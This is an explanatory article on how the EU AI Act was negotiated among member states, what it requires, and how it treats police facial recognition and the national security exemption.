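# The EU AI Act as common law for 27 countries: how it was negotiated, what stayed national, and what other regions can learn

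## How the EU makes law and what the AI Act contains

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for artificial intelligence in all 27 member states. It bans a short list of uses, sets detailed requirements for AI in sensitive settings such as recruitment and medical devices, and places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes it as the world's first transnational AI regulation with concrete enforcement measures. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under a July 2026 amendment, its main rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

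The EU falls between a federal state and an ordinary international organisation. Its members have given it, by treaty, the power to make binding law in some fields and have kept other fields for themselves. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the general principles, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out powers and procedures. Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and the Court of Justice of the EU can annul a law that lacks one.

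### From proposal to adoption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law. The European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then decide on it. (The Council of Europe, which has its own AI treaty, is a separate organisation.) The Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure* that governments, Parliament or a citizens' initiative may ask the Commission for a proposal, but outside a few fields only the Commission can make one. The Commission also sends each proposal to the national parliaments for review. A proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council agree on the same text.

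Inside the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and a committee of the member states' ambassadors, called Coreper, handles the politically sensitive ones. The member state that holds the six-month Presidency chairs the work and drafts the compromises. This work usually produces a general approach, the position the governments agree on before they negotiate with Parliament. In Parliament, a committee does the equivalent work under a rapporteur, the member in charge of the file. The committee may open negotiations on the basis of its own report unless a tenth of all members, or a committee that gave an opinion on the file, ask for a vote of the full Parliament. In the 2019–2024 term, members challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates and overturned none (Del Monte, 2025, *Understanding trilogue*).

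The two institutions then have up to three readings to agree, but they settle most laws in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission that the treaties do not mention. There were 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term, when 86% of proposals passed at first reading. Third readings had already fallen out of use. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the emerging compromise. Staff settle the technical passages between meetings and leave the contested ones to the politicians. The rapporteur leads the negotiations for Parliament, and the government holding the Council Presidency leads them on behalf of all 27 member states.

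The deal still needs formal approval from both sides. Members of Parliament may in principle table amendments at that stage, but Del Monte notes that any amendment they adopted would force a new negotiation with the Council. The text agreed in the trilogue is therefore very nearly the law. This is efficient, but it is also what critics usually object to. In a case on access to the four-column documents, the EU judges found that negotiators' patchy reports to committee did not make up for the lack of transparency.

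The AI Act followed this route. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. European Sources Online gives the later dates: the Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, Parliament endorsed its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators reached agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

### The vote in the Council

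The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states, which means 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). An abstention counts as a vote against.

Any thirteen governments can stop a law, because the remaining fourteen are one short of the number needed to pass it. A smaller group can also stop it if the group has at least four members and their countries hold more than 35% of the EU's population. Negotiators usually mean this smaller group when they refer to a blocking minority. If only three governments object, the law passes even when the other 24 represent less than 65% of the population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain the four-member requirement as a limit on larger states joining together to stop proposals.

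No single government can veto a draft under this rule. A government that dislikes a draft has to find allies or trade its support for changes. The Presidency can also count the likely votes, so much of the bargaining happens well before the vote.

### Regulation, directive and three degrees of common law

EU lawmakers can use two main forms of law, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) points out that under Article 288 TFEU a regulation needs no further measures from national governments, that individuals can rely on it in ordinary national courts, and that it binds private companies as well as states. A directive sets goals, and each member state writes its own law to reach them, so the 27 national laws seldom match in detail.

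EU lawmakers decide how much room a law leaves for national differences separately from whether it is a directive or a regulation. A directive can forbid stricter national rules, and a regulation can permit them. Suppose a company in Estonia makes a program that ranks job applicants and sells it in Estonia, Austria and Portugal. Suppose also that Estonia has no special rules for such programs, Austria requires a yearly test for bias, and Portugal requires a person to review each rejection.

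Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules and accepts products lawfully sold in the others. The Estonian program can be sold in Austria without the yearly test, unless Austria can show that a strong public interest justifies requiring it. Austrian competitors still have to pay for the test, and will presumably ask their government to justify the difference.

Minimum harmonisation gives the three countries a common floor, such as one bias test before sale. Estonia requires nothing more, while Austria also keeps its yearly test and Portugal keeps its human review. Applicants in all three countries gain some protection, but the company still has to prepare for three sets of rules.

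Under full harmonisation, countries must all require the same single test and cannot add to it, so the company builds one product and keeps one set of documents. Austria has to give up the yearly test, even if its voters want it.

The AI Act leans heavily towards full harmonisation, as its recitals, the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's articles, show. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bars member states from limiting how anyone develops, sells or uses AI systems, unless the Act expressly permits it. One exception is Article 2(11), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It provides only minimum harmonisation, letting states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI. Recital 9 also leaves in place national labour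 law and laws that protect minors, as long as they are not specific to AI. Under the real Act, Portugal might keep its human review if job applicants count as workers. Austria would probably have to drop its yearly test, which places a burden on the product's maker.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARLA* that harmonisation also depends on whether companies, certifiers and authorities interpret the same wording consistently. In their example, an engineer asked to assess a system's robustness looks for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer reading the same article thinks about obligations and the state of the art. If each country reconciles these readings differently, the Estonian company still has to meet different requirements in each market.

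### Article 114 and the argument from the market

The EU has no general power to regulate AI. But Article 114 TFEU lets Parliament and Council bring national laws closer together so that the internal market works, meaning the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Laws based on Article 114 go through the ordinary procedure with qualified majority voting, so they do not need unanimity. They must, however, address a market problem. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade.

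Recital 3 of the AI Act explains why the EU adopted common rules. AI systems circulate easily across borders, and some member states "have already explored the adoption of national rules". Diverging national rules may fragment the market and leave companies unsure what the law requires, which uniform obligations would prevent.

The recital is thin evidence. It names no country and no national AI law that was already obstructing trade, and its wording is tentative ("explored", "may"). The Court does allow harmonisation to prevent future obstacles to trade if they are likely. Because AI is so easy to sell across borders, it was reasonable to expect such obstacles, though they were not certain. Harmonisation also had a political advantage, because governments that wanted strong protection and governments that wanted light regulation could both prefer one set of rules to 27.

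The legal basis partly explains why a law about rights reads like a law about machinery or toys. Lewis and colleagues trace the Act's design to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's scheme for product safety. Under it, lawmakers set essential requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, manufacturers show compliance before sale, and national authorities inspect the market afterwards. The Act extends the scheme from health and safety to fundamental rights, and from particular classes of product to a technology found in all of them. It is still unsettled how a market inspector should establish that a hiring tool has breached someone's fundamental rights.

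Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU legislate on personal data, is the legal basis for only a small part of the Act. Recital 3 limits it to the rules on three uses of AI in police work: remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), risk assessments of individuals, and sorting people into categories by biometric data. Article 114 is the legal basis for the rest of the Act and for all of its amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

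### What the Act contains

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and most systems fall into the lowest class, which carries almost no new duties. At the top are the prohibitions. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- prediction of individual criminal offences
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
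- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generation of intimate images without consent, or of child sexual abuse material

Several of these have exceptions, above all the one on police use of biometric identification. The last item came with the 2026 amendment.

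High-risk systems are legal but carry most of the Act's obligations. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers fields such as education, employment, credit scoring and biometrics. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example, so the invented hiring program would be high-risk. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep records, inform the deployer who will use the system, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lewis and colleagues note that the provider certifies its own compliance for most Annex III uses, with the exception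 of remote biometric identification.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whatever a system's risk class. Providers have to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. They also have to mark the output of systems that generate images, sound, video or text as AI-generated. Deployers have to label deepfakes.

During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Product-safety law assumes that a product has a particular purpose, which these models lack. Providers must document their models and inform companies that build on them. They must also respect copyright holders' opt-outs and publish a detailed summary of the training material, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports in *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* (2024). Providers of models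 that pose systemic risk have further duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents.

The ceilings for fines in the consolidated text of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 follow the same order. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The limit for most other breaches, and for providers of general-purpose models, is €15 million or 3%. For large companies, the higher figure applies.

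The Act applies in stages. In 2026 Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. The dates below come from the amended articles and the timetable in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), updated in October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
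| Duties for general-purpose models; governance bodies; most penalties | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties and most remaining rules; fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (supervised test programme) in operation for each member state | 2 August 2027 |
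| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it start to apply does not have to comply until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

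### National identity and the division of powers

EU law protects national identity in a narrower sense than the everyday one, which covers a country's language, its habits and perhaps its attitude to the police or to business. Article 4(2) TEU obliges the Union to respect essential state functions and national identities, as inherent in the member states' fundamental political and constitutional structures, including regional and local self-government. It also makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. In a case decided in 2010, an Austrian woman had acquired a surname with a princely title through adoption in Germany. The Austrian authorities entered the full name in the civil register, then removed the title about fifteen years later. The Court of Justice accepted the correction, although it restricted her freedom of movement, because the abolition of the nobility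 was part of Austria's identity as a republic. A member state's preference for lighter or stricter AI regulation has no comparable protection.

Governments have kept other powers over AI simply because they negotiated for them. The clause on workers preserves one such power, and Article 99 leaves each state to set its own penalty rules within the common ceilings. These powers are less secure because Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council could remove them by amending the Act, whereas changing Article 4(2) requires every member state to agree.

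How much of the Act is common and how much national depends on who writes the rules, who enforces them and what is exempt. Parliament and Council wrote the articles, but much of the working detail comes from the Commission, which may amend or supplement parts of the Act, and from private European standards bodies, which draft the technical specifications. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendment widened its remit to most AI systems that a company builds on its own group's models and to those embedded in very large online platforms. Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's text exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, people who use AI privately, and any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The last exemption applies whatever type of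 body carries out the work, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service.

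## How 27 governments reached a common position, 2018 to 2022

On 10 April 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, 25 European countries signed a declaration to cooperate on AI research and competitiveness, and on the social, ethical and legal questions that AI raises. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists 23 of today's 27 member states as signatories, along with Norway and the United Kingdom. The other four member states, Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia, joined by July.

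The declaration was not binding. The Commission said at the time that cooperation would mean stronger research centres, shared funding schemes and exchanges of views, and that legal questions "should also be considered". Governments could therefore sign it without knowing whether they wanted a law. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the declaration as a joint effort to regulate AI while keeping Europe competitive, but it only acquired that purpose later.

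At the end of 2018 the Commission published a coordinated plan, which gave the national AI strategies a common framework. Some governments already had a strategy, usually meant to attract research and investment. An appendix to the Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) compared the strategies and their funding. This work gave officials some practice in working together, but it did not settle how strict a common law should be.

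### What governments wanted before the proposal

The disagreements became public in 2020, when the Commission consulted on a white paper about regulating AI. The Commission suggested binding requirements for high-risk systems only. A system would normally be high-risk if both its sector and its intended use carried significant risks, although a few uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, could be considered high-risk in any sector. Other systems could carry a voluntary quality label.

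Denmark organised the best-known response. In June the D9+ (2020), an informal group of digitally advanced member states, announced that it would seek a joint position with other governments. Denmark and 13 other member states then issued a non-paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, which *Politico* reported on 8 October as a warning against over-regulation. The other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Together the 14 governments could have blocked a law in the Council, but they were one short of the number needed to pass one.

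The 14 governments accepted EU legislation for serious risks that existing laws did not cover, so they were less hostile to regulation than the press report suggests. They wanted the high-risk category to be "the exception rather than the rule". For everything else they preferred soft law, such as self-regulation and a voluntary European label that would let companies compete on trustworthiness. In its own reply to the white paper, the Danish government accepted a new framework for serious risks, including discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries.

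Germany asked for considerably more in its reply, the *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*. It wanted a definition of AI that would cover as many applications as possible. It also wanted more than two levels of risk, because it doubted that existing law was enough for systems just below the high-risk line. Under its proposals, high-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment before sale and appear in a register, and their operators would have to report accidents. Even the voluntary label would expire regularly and carry penalties for misuse. Germany held the Council Presidency in the second half of 2020, which may be another reason it did not sign the Danish-led paper.

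The 14 governments feared that the white paper's test for high risk would classify too much AI as risky, while Germany objected that it would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors. Both sides proposed much the same remedy, which was to judge a risk by how serious and how likely the harm would be. They also agreed that the rules should be European, so they could work on the same draft and argue about what it should classify as high risk.

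### How the drafts worked

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and a Council working party on telecommunications examined it under four presidencies. The Portuguese presidency held the first meetings, and the other three wrote the drafts. The dates come mainly from the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022).

| Date | Presidency | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | Portugal | First discussions and workshops |
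| 29 November 2021 | Slovenia | Partial draft: Articles 1–7 and the first three annexes |
| January–June 2022 | France | Articles 8–85 in instalments; first complete draft on 17 June |
| July 2022 | Czech Republic | Debate on policy options, used for the second draft |
| September 2022 | Czech Republic | Third draft |
| October–November 2022 | Czech Republic | Fourth draft and final version |
| 18 November 2022 | Czech Republic | Ambassadors in Coreper agree to the final version |
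| 6 December 2022 | Czech Republic | Ministers adopt the general approach |

Much of the negotiation took place in writing. Slovenia asked for comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 governments replied, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). The comment tables of the Council of the EU (2022) have one column for the draft, one for new wording and one for explanations, so a government that disliked an article was expected to propose a better one. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) collects comments from 17 named governments, including Denmark, France, Italy and Poland but not Germany. In one comment, a government complained that the proposal left the division of powers between the EU and its members unclear in fields such as employment and law enforcement.

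The presidencies' progress reports are less specific, attributing objections to "some Member States" or "many delegations". This makes it easier to establish what governments disputed than which side each one took.

Many objections were practical. The Commission wanted the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors. Some governments replied that this was almost impossible and should be an aim, not an absolute requirement. France then relaxed the data rules and several others.

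The Czech Presidency, which wanted a general approach by December, began by narrowing the discussion. In the *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (Council of the EU, 2022), it asked governments for direction on four issues, which the third draft lists as the definition of AI, the high-risk classification, enforcement and the exclusion of national security (Council of the EU, 2022). It then based the next drafts on the answers most governments preferred.

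### What counts as AI, and as high-risk AI

The Commission had defined AI partly through an annex that listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, methods based on logic and encoded knowledge, and statistical methods. The last group was so wide that a bank's decades-old formula for scoring loan applicants could arguably have counted as AI. The Commission also wanted to update the annex by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

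The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022) notes that some governments found the definition of an AI system too broad and ambiguous, and that some thought the Commission's power to update the annexes was too wide. Slovenia had already added a requirement, in the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), that a system must work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Czech Presidency narrowed the definition further, to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge, and deleted the annex listing AI techniques. The Commission could still specify the techniques, but only by implementing act, on which a committee of national officials votes first. This kept the definition flexible but gave governments more control over it.

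Several governments also feared that the high-risk classification would cover harmless software. Under the Commission's proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however small its part in a decision. According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, the Czech Presidency's second draft exempted systems from the high-risk class if their output was "purely accessory" to the human decision. A program that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk, but one that only puts their CVs into the same layout probably would not.

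Both the Danish-led group and Germany could accept this, since Germany had also said that applications without potential for harm needed no special control. But the filter has a weakness, because the company selling a system will usually be the first to judge whether its output is accessory, and has good reason to say that it is.

Governments also traded individual entries in Annex III. Slovenia added pollution control systems and systems used in insurance. By December the pollution entry had gone and the insurance entry covered only life and health policies. Critical digital infrastructure stayed on the list, but three uses by public authorities came off: deepfake detection by police, crime analytics, and checks on the authenticity of travel documents.

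### Social scoring and the police

The Commission had proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Slovenia extended the ban to private companies in the first draft, and every later version kept the extension. Neither progress report lists it among the open disputes. The governments that had asked for light rules accepted it without recorded resistance, presumably because few European companies stood to lose from it.

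Governments found it harder to agree on police use. The Commission wanted to ban live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions, and to class many other police systems as high-risk. Some governments asked for a separate law, or at least a separate chapter, for police, migration and asylum authorities. The vast majority preferred to keep one law for all sectors, but some of them asked for stricter limits on police and others for looser ones.

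The presidencies kept the single law but added exemptions. The Slovenian presidency lengthened the list of purposes for which police could use live identification. The Commission's proposal had excluded only military systems from the Act, and Slovenia also excluded national security, citing the treaty clause that reserves it to the member states. The French presidency allowed police in urgent cases to use a high-risk system that had not passed its conformity assessment and request permission afterwards. The Council's general approach kept the ban on live identification with its exceptions, but the final police clauses were settled later, in negotiations with Parliament.

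### General-purpose AI through three drafts

The Commission's proposal based duties on a system's intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose AI. If the Estonian company in the earlier example built its hiring program on another firm's language model, the program would be high-risk, but the proposal did not make clear what duties the model's developer had.

Slovenia answered that the developer had no duties under the Act. Under the first paragraph of its new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who sold the system under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on all the provider's duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning that such systems "should not be considered as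 having an intended purpose". Slovenia also pointed out that the developer may have little influence over what customers do with the system. However, the proposal would have made the Estonian company responsible for training data it had never seen.

In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, France replaced the whole article with three new ones that reversed its effect. General-purpose systems that "may be used" in a high-risk way would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, accuracy and security, and most of those on instructions for users. France left out the requirements on automatic record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on how a customer sets the system up. Developers would assess their own compliance, keep their documentation for ten years, and give companies further down the supply chain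 the information they needed, subject to protection for trade secrets.

The most important change, in Article 4b(6), was that any reference to a system's intended purpose in the borrowed requirements would be read as a reference to its possible use as a high-risk system. Because a general-purpose system could be used in recruitment, credit scoring and many other fields on the high-risk list, this change brought nearly all general-purpose systems within the rules.

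France proposed two exemptions from the requirements. The first covered developers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided that they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The second covered all small and medium-sized companies. It would have exempted most European start-ups and left the requirements to fall largely on big, mostly American, developers.

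The Czech Presidency kept the French principle but delayed its effect until an implementing act had specified how some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment. According to the explanatory note to the general approach, member states would "keep the final say". Governments could thus agree that developers should have some duties without agreeing on what those duties were. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, twelve days after the ambassadors had settled this wording and six days before ministers adopted it.

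### Unanimity, with a reservation

Coreper unanimously sent the final version to the ministers, although a qualified majority would have been enough. Germany added a statement to the minutes (Council of the EU, *Statement by Germany*, 2022). The government supported the general approach but saw "some need for improvements", and it expected negotiators to consider its written comments of 8 November in the talks with Parliament. Such a statement does not change the law, but it lets a government vote in favour without abandoning its objections and puts them on record before the trilogues begin.

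The unanimous vote does not prove that the governments fully agreed, since each knew it would vote again on the final law and some of the hardest questions had been left to implementing acts. Still, the changes satisfied some critics. In a statement published by the Bulgarian Industrial Association (2022) the day before the vote, business groups praised the new definition and the high-risk classification, though they expected the Act to limit the use of AI in Europe.

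### Cautious and permissive countries

Accounts of the AI Act often divide the member states into a cautious group, typified by Germany, and a permissive group around Denmark. If this division were real and stable, something should explain it. The 14 signatories of 2020 are a useful test because they committed to a position before bargaining over the articles began.

The countries on the list differed in legal tradition and governing party, so neither explains the list. Ireland has common law, France and Spain have civil codes, and the Nordic countries have a legal tradition of their own. At the time, social democrats led the governments of Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Portugal, national conservatives governed Poland, and liberals headed the Dutch and Luxembourg coalitions.

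Administrative capacity mattered mainly in the debate about enforcement. France gave member states more time to set up their authorities and more freedom in choosing them, which suggests that some were worried about the work involved. Other governments worried that leaving too much to national authorities would undermine the law. Neither worry shows whether a country wanted strict or light rules for companies.

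Industrial interests explain more, at least for France. In *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Briganti Dini (2025) treats France as the EU's leading country in AI and finds it hedging between the EU, the United States and China. France signed the 2020 paper and wrote the Council's strictest draft on general-purpose AI in 2022. In 2023, when it had a developer of its own to protect, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models. The 2022 draft is weaker evidence of France's own preferences, because France held the Council Presidency and had to write a text that other governments could accept.

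A country's position also depends on which ministry speaks for it. Most signatories of the 2020 paper held economic, trade or digital portfolios, and interior ministries had other priorities. The German reply shows both attitudes. Germany wanted a register and accident reports for high-risk systems, but argued that its security agencies would bear too much of the burden because the systems they use are almost all high-risk. It proposed that one central body handle registration for all these agencies, and suggested considering the same for certification.

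Haziyev's (2025) master's thesis, *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, traces the French position to a centralised state and a wish for strategic autonomy, and the German position to federalism, a coordinated market economy and a public debate centred on ethics. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements, which are better evidence of how governments justified their positions than of how they reached them. Comparing only France and Germany also cannot separate the causes, because the two countries differ on all of these points. And traits that change slowly cannot easily explain a position that changes within a year or two.

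Briganti Dini sorts governments' positions into nationalist, Atlanticist (close to the United States) and Europeanist. Most governments fit more than one group, and only Hungary appears as clearly nationalist, because of its mass biometric surveillance. The chapter analyses EU leaders' speeches systematically but relies on press reports and earlier research for the member states, so it reveals little about bargaining inside the Council. Briganti Dini attributes the narrower definition of AI to cooperation, accompanied by lobbying, with the United States and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. American officials did try to influence the drafts. The U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) praises the overall design but raises concerns about the Czech changes. However, Slovenia had begun to narrow the definition almost a year earlier, after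 written comments from member states, so foreign pressure can be only part of the explanation.

Briganti Dini also reports that nine member states had rejected facial recognition for police investigations or had no plans to adopt it: Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. Six of the nine had signed the Danish-led paper, so it is hard to describe the signatories as a permissive camp. Several governments that wanted light rules for companies were holding back from one of the most contested uses of AI by the state. The list describes police practice around 2021, not votes in the Council.

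## Face recognition by police and the exemption for national security

Around 2021, nine countries had either rejected face recognition for their police or had no plans to use it. Five of them (Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and Slovakia) still resisted EU limits on police AI in the last weeks of the negotiations. Governments traded clauses across most of the Act, but on policing and national security they tried above all to keep the power to decide for themselves.

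The main dispute was about remote biometric identification, in which a camera captures the faces in a crowd, without the people's active involvement, and software turns each face into a numerical template and compares it with a database. Under the Act, the process is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. According to Recital 32, live use is especially risky because it affects people immediately and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result.

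### The positions of 2023

On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live identification in public places, with no exception for the police. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that a cross-party majority supported the ban. Parliament also wanted to forbid searches of recorded footage unless a judge approved them for a serious crime that had already happened.

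The Council's general approach let police use live identification to find victims, prevent attacks and look for suspects. The suspected offence had to be one of the 32 kinds on the European arrest warrant's list, with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or another offence with a maximum of at least five.

The best evidence of what individual governments wanted is a journalistic investigation. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and interviews with people who took part. On 18 November 2022, when the ambassadors approved the general approach, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at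 a later meeting. Together, these nine countries have over 40% of the EU's population, enough to have blocked the law.

Governments made more specific requests in the autumn of 2023. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted more crimes on the list for live identification, and Greece demanded an exclusion for prisons and border zones. Denmark argued that any ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. Spain, which held the Presidency, defended software that predicts crime. France asked that searches based on visible signs of religion or political opinion, such as a badge, remain allowed for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

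The minutes are good evidence of what governments asked for but weaker evidence of who changed the text. Slovenia had put the national security exclusion into the Council's draft a year before France's remark, so France was defending an existing clause. The large countries also did not all agree. The German coalition that took office in December 2021 had promised to seek an EU ban on biometric recognition in public places, and Haziyev counts biometric safeguards among the main disputes between France and Germany.

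By November 2023 Parliament was considering allowing limited police use of face recognition in exchange for concessions elsewhere. An official who attended the final trilogue in December told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were already exhausted when they reached the prohibitions at six in the morning. The governments kept narrower versions of their exceptions. The final list has 16 offences, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

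### The rules on live identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. One such purpose is searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists two others. Police may act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 types of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Because national criminal law sets these sentences, the same act can justify a live search in one country but not in another.

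Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Recital 34, also in DATUREX's collection, limits the search to the time, area and people strictly necessary. Before using the system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it.

The police also need permission from a court, or from an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results, although Recital 35 in DATUREX's copy exempts input that they acquired lawfully under another law. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output, so a match cannot be the only ground for an arrest. The police must report each use to the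 national market surveillance and data protection authorities.

Under Article 5(5), police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law that permits it. That law must set out how police apply for permission and who supervises them, and name the purposes and offences it covers. A state could allow live identification only to search for missing people, or keep the ban without exceptions by passing no such law. The Commission's 2021 proposal already left this choice to the member states.

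Article 5(5) also lets states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification. This part of the Act is therefore minimum harmonisation.

Even the Act's minimum limits on live police identification do not cover all 27 countries. The ban rests on Article 16 TFEU, and treaty protocols allow Denmark and Ireland to stay out of some EU rules on police and criminal justice. Under Recital 41 of the Act, these rules do not bind Denmark. Recital 40 makes a similar exception for Ireland, to the extent that Ireland remains outside the related rules on police cooperation.

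### Recorded footage and the closed register

Police more often have a recording and want to know who is in it. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live systems from those that search material collected earlier. The Act classes systems that search earlier material as high-risk, so police may use them under conditions.

| | Live identification | Search of recorded footage |
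|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Banned, with exceptions | Permitted as high-risk |
| Offences that can justify it | 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offence |
| Permission | Court or independent authority | Court or administrative authority; none for the first identification of a suspect |
| Deadline for late requests | 24 hours, urgent cases only | 48 hours |
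| National law to permit it | Required by the Act | Not required by the Act |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed | Allowed |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

If a shop's camera films a robbery, the exception for a first identification lets police compare the robber's face with a database without asking a court, as long as they rely on objective facts linked to the offence. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person. But until these conditions apply in December 2027, only data protection law and national law limit such searches.

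Most high-risk systems will appear in a public EU database, but entries for police, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. A statement by rights groups, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), objected to this secrecy before the final negotiations. Governments have an obvious reason for it, since a detailed entry could help a suspect avoid detection, but people can hardly complain about a system they do not know exists.

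### What counts as national security

None of these rules applies to the military, defence and national security systems that Article 2(3) excludes from the Act, whether a public body or a private contractor runs them. In October 2022, the Czech Presidency's options included keeping national security out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty as well, to match the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*.

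The Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, but Recital 24 brings a system back under the Act when someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The exclusion is therefore narrower than Maggiore and colleagues suggest when they warn that police could now freely monitor climate protests with AI if they have national security concerns. A police force that scans a march for people who broke windows is investigating a crime, so the Act applies. But the government itself first decides which purpose it is pursuing. If it chooses national security, it has no duty under the Act to register the system or ask a court for permission, and outsiders may never learn of the decision.

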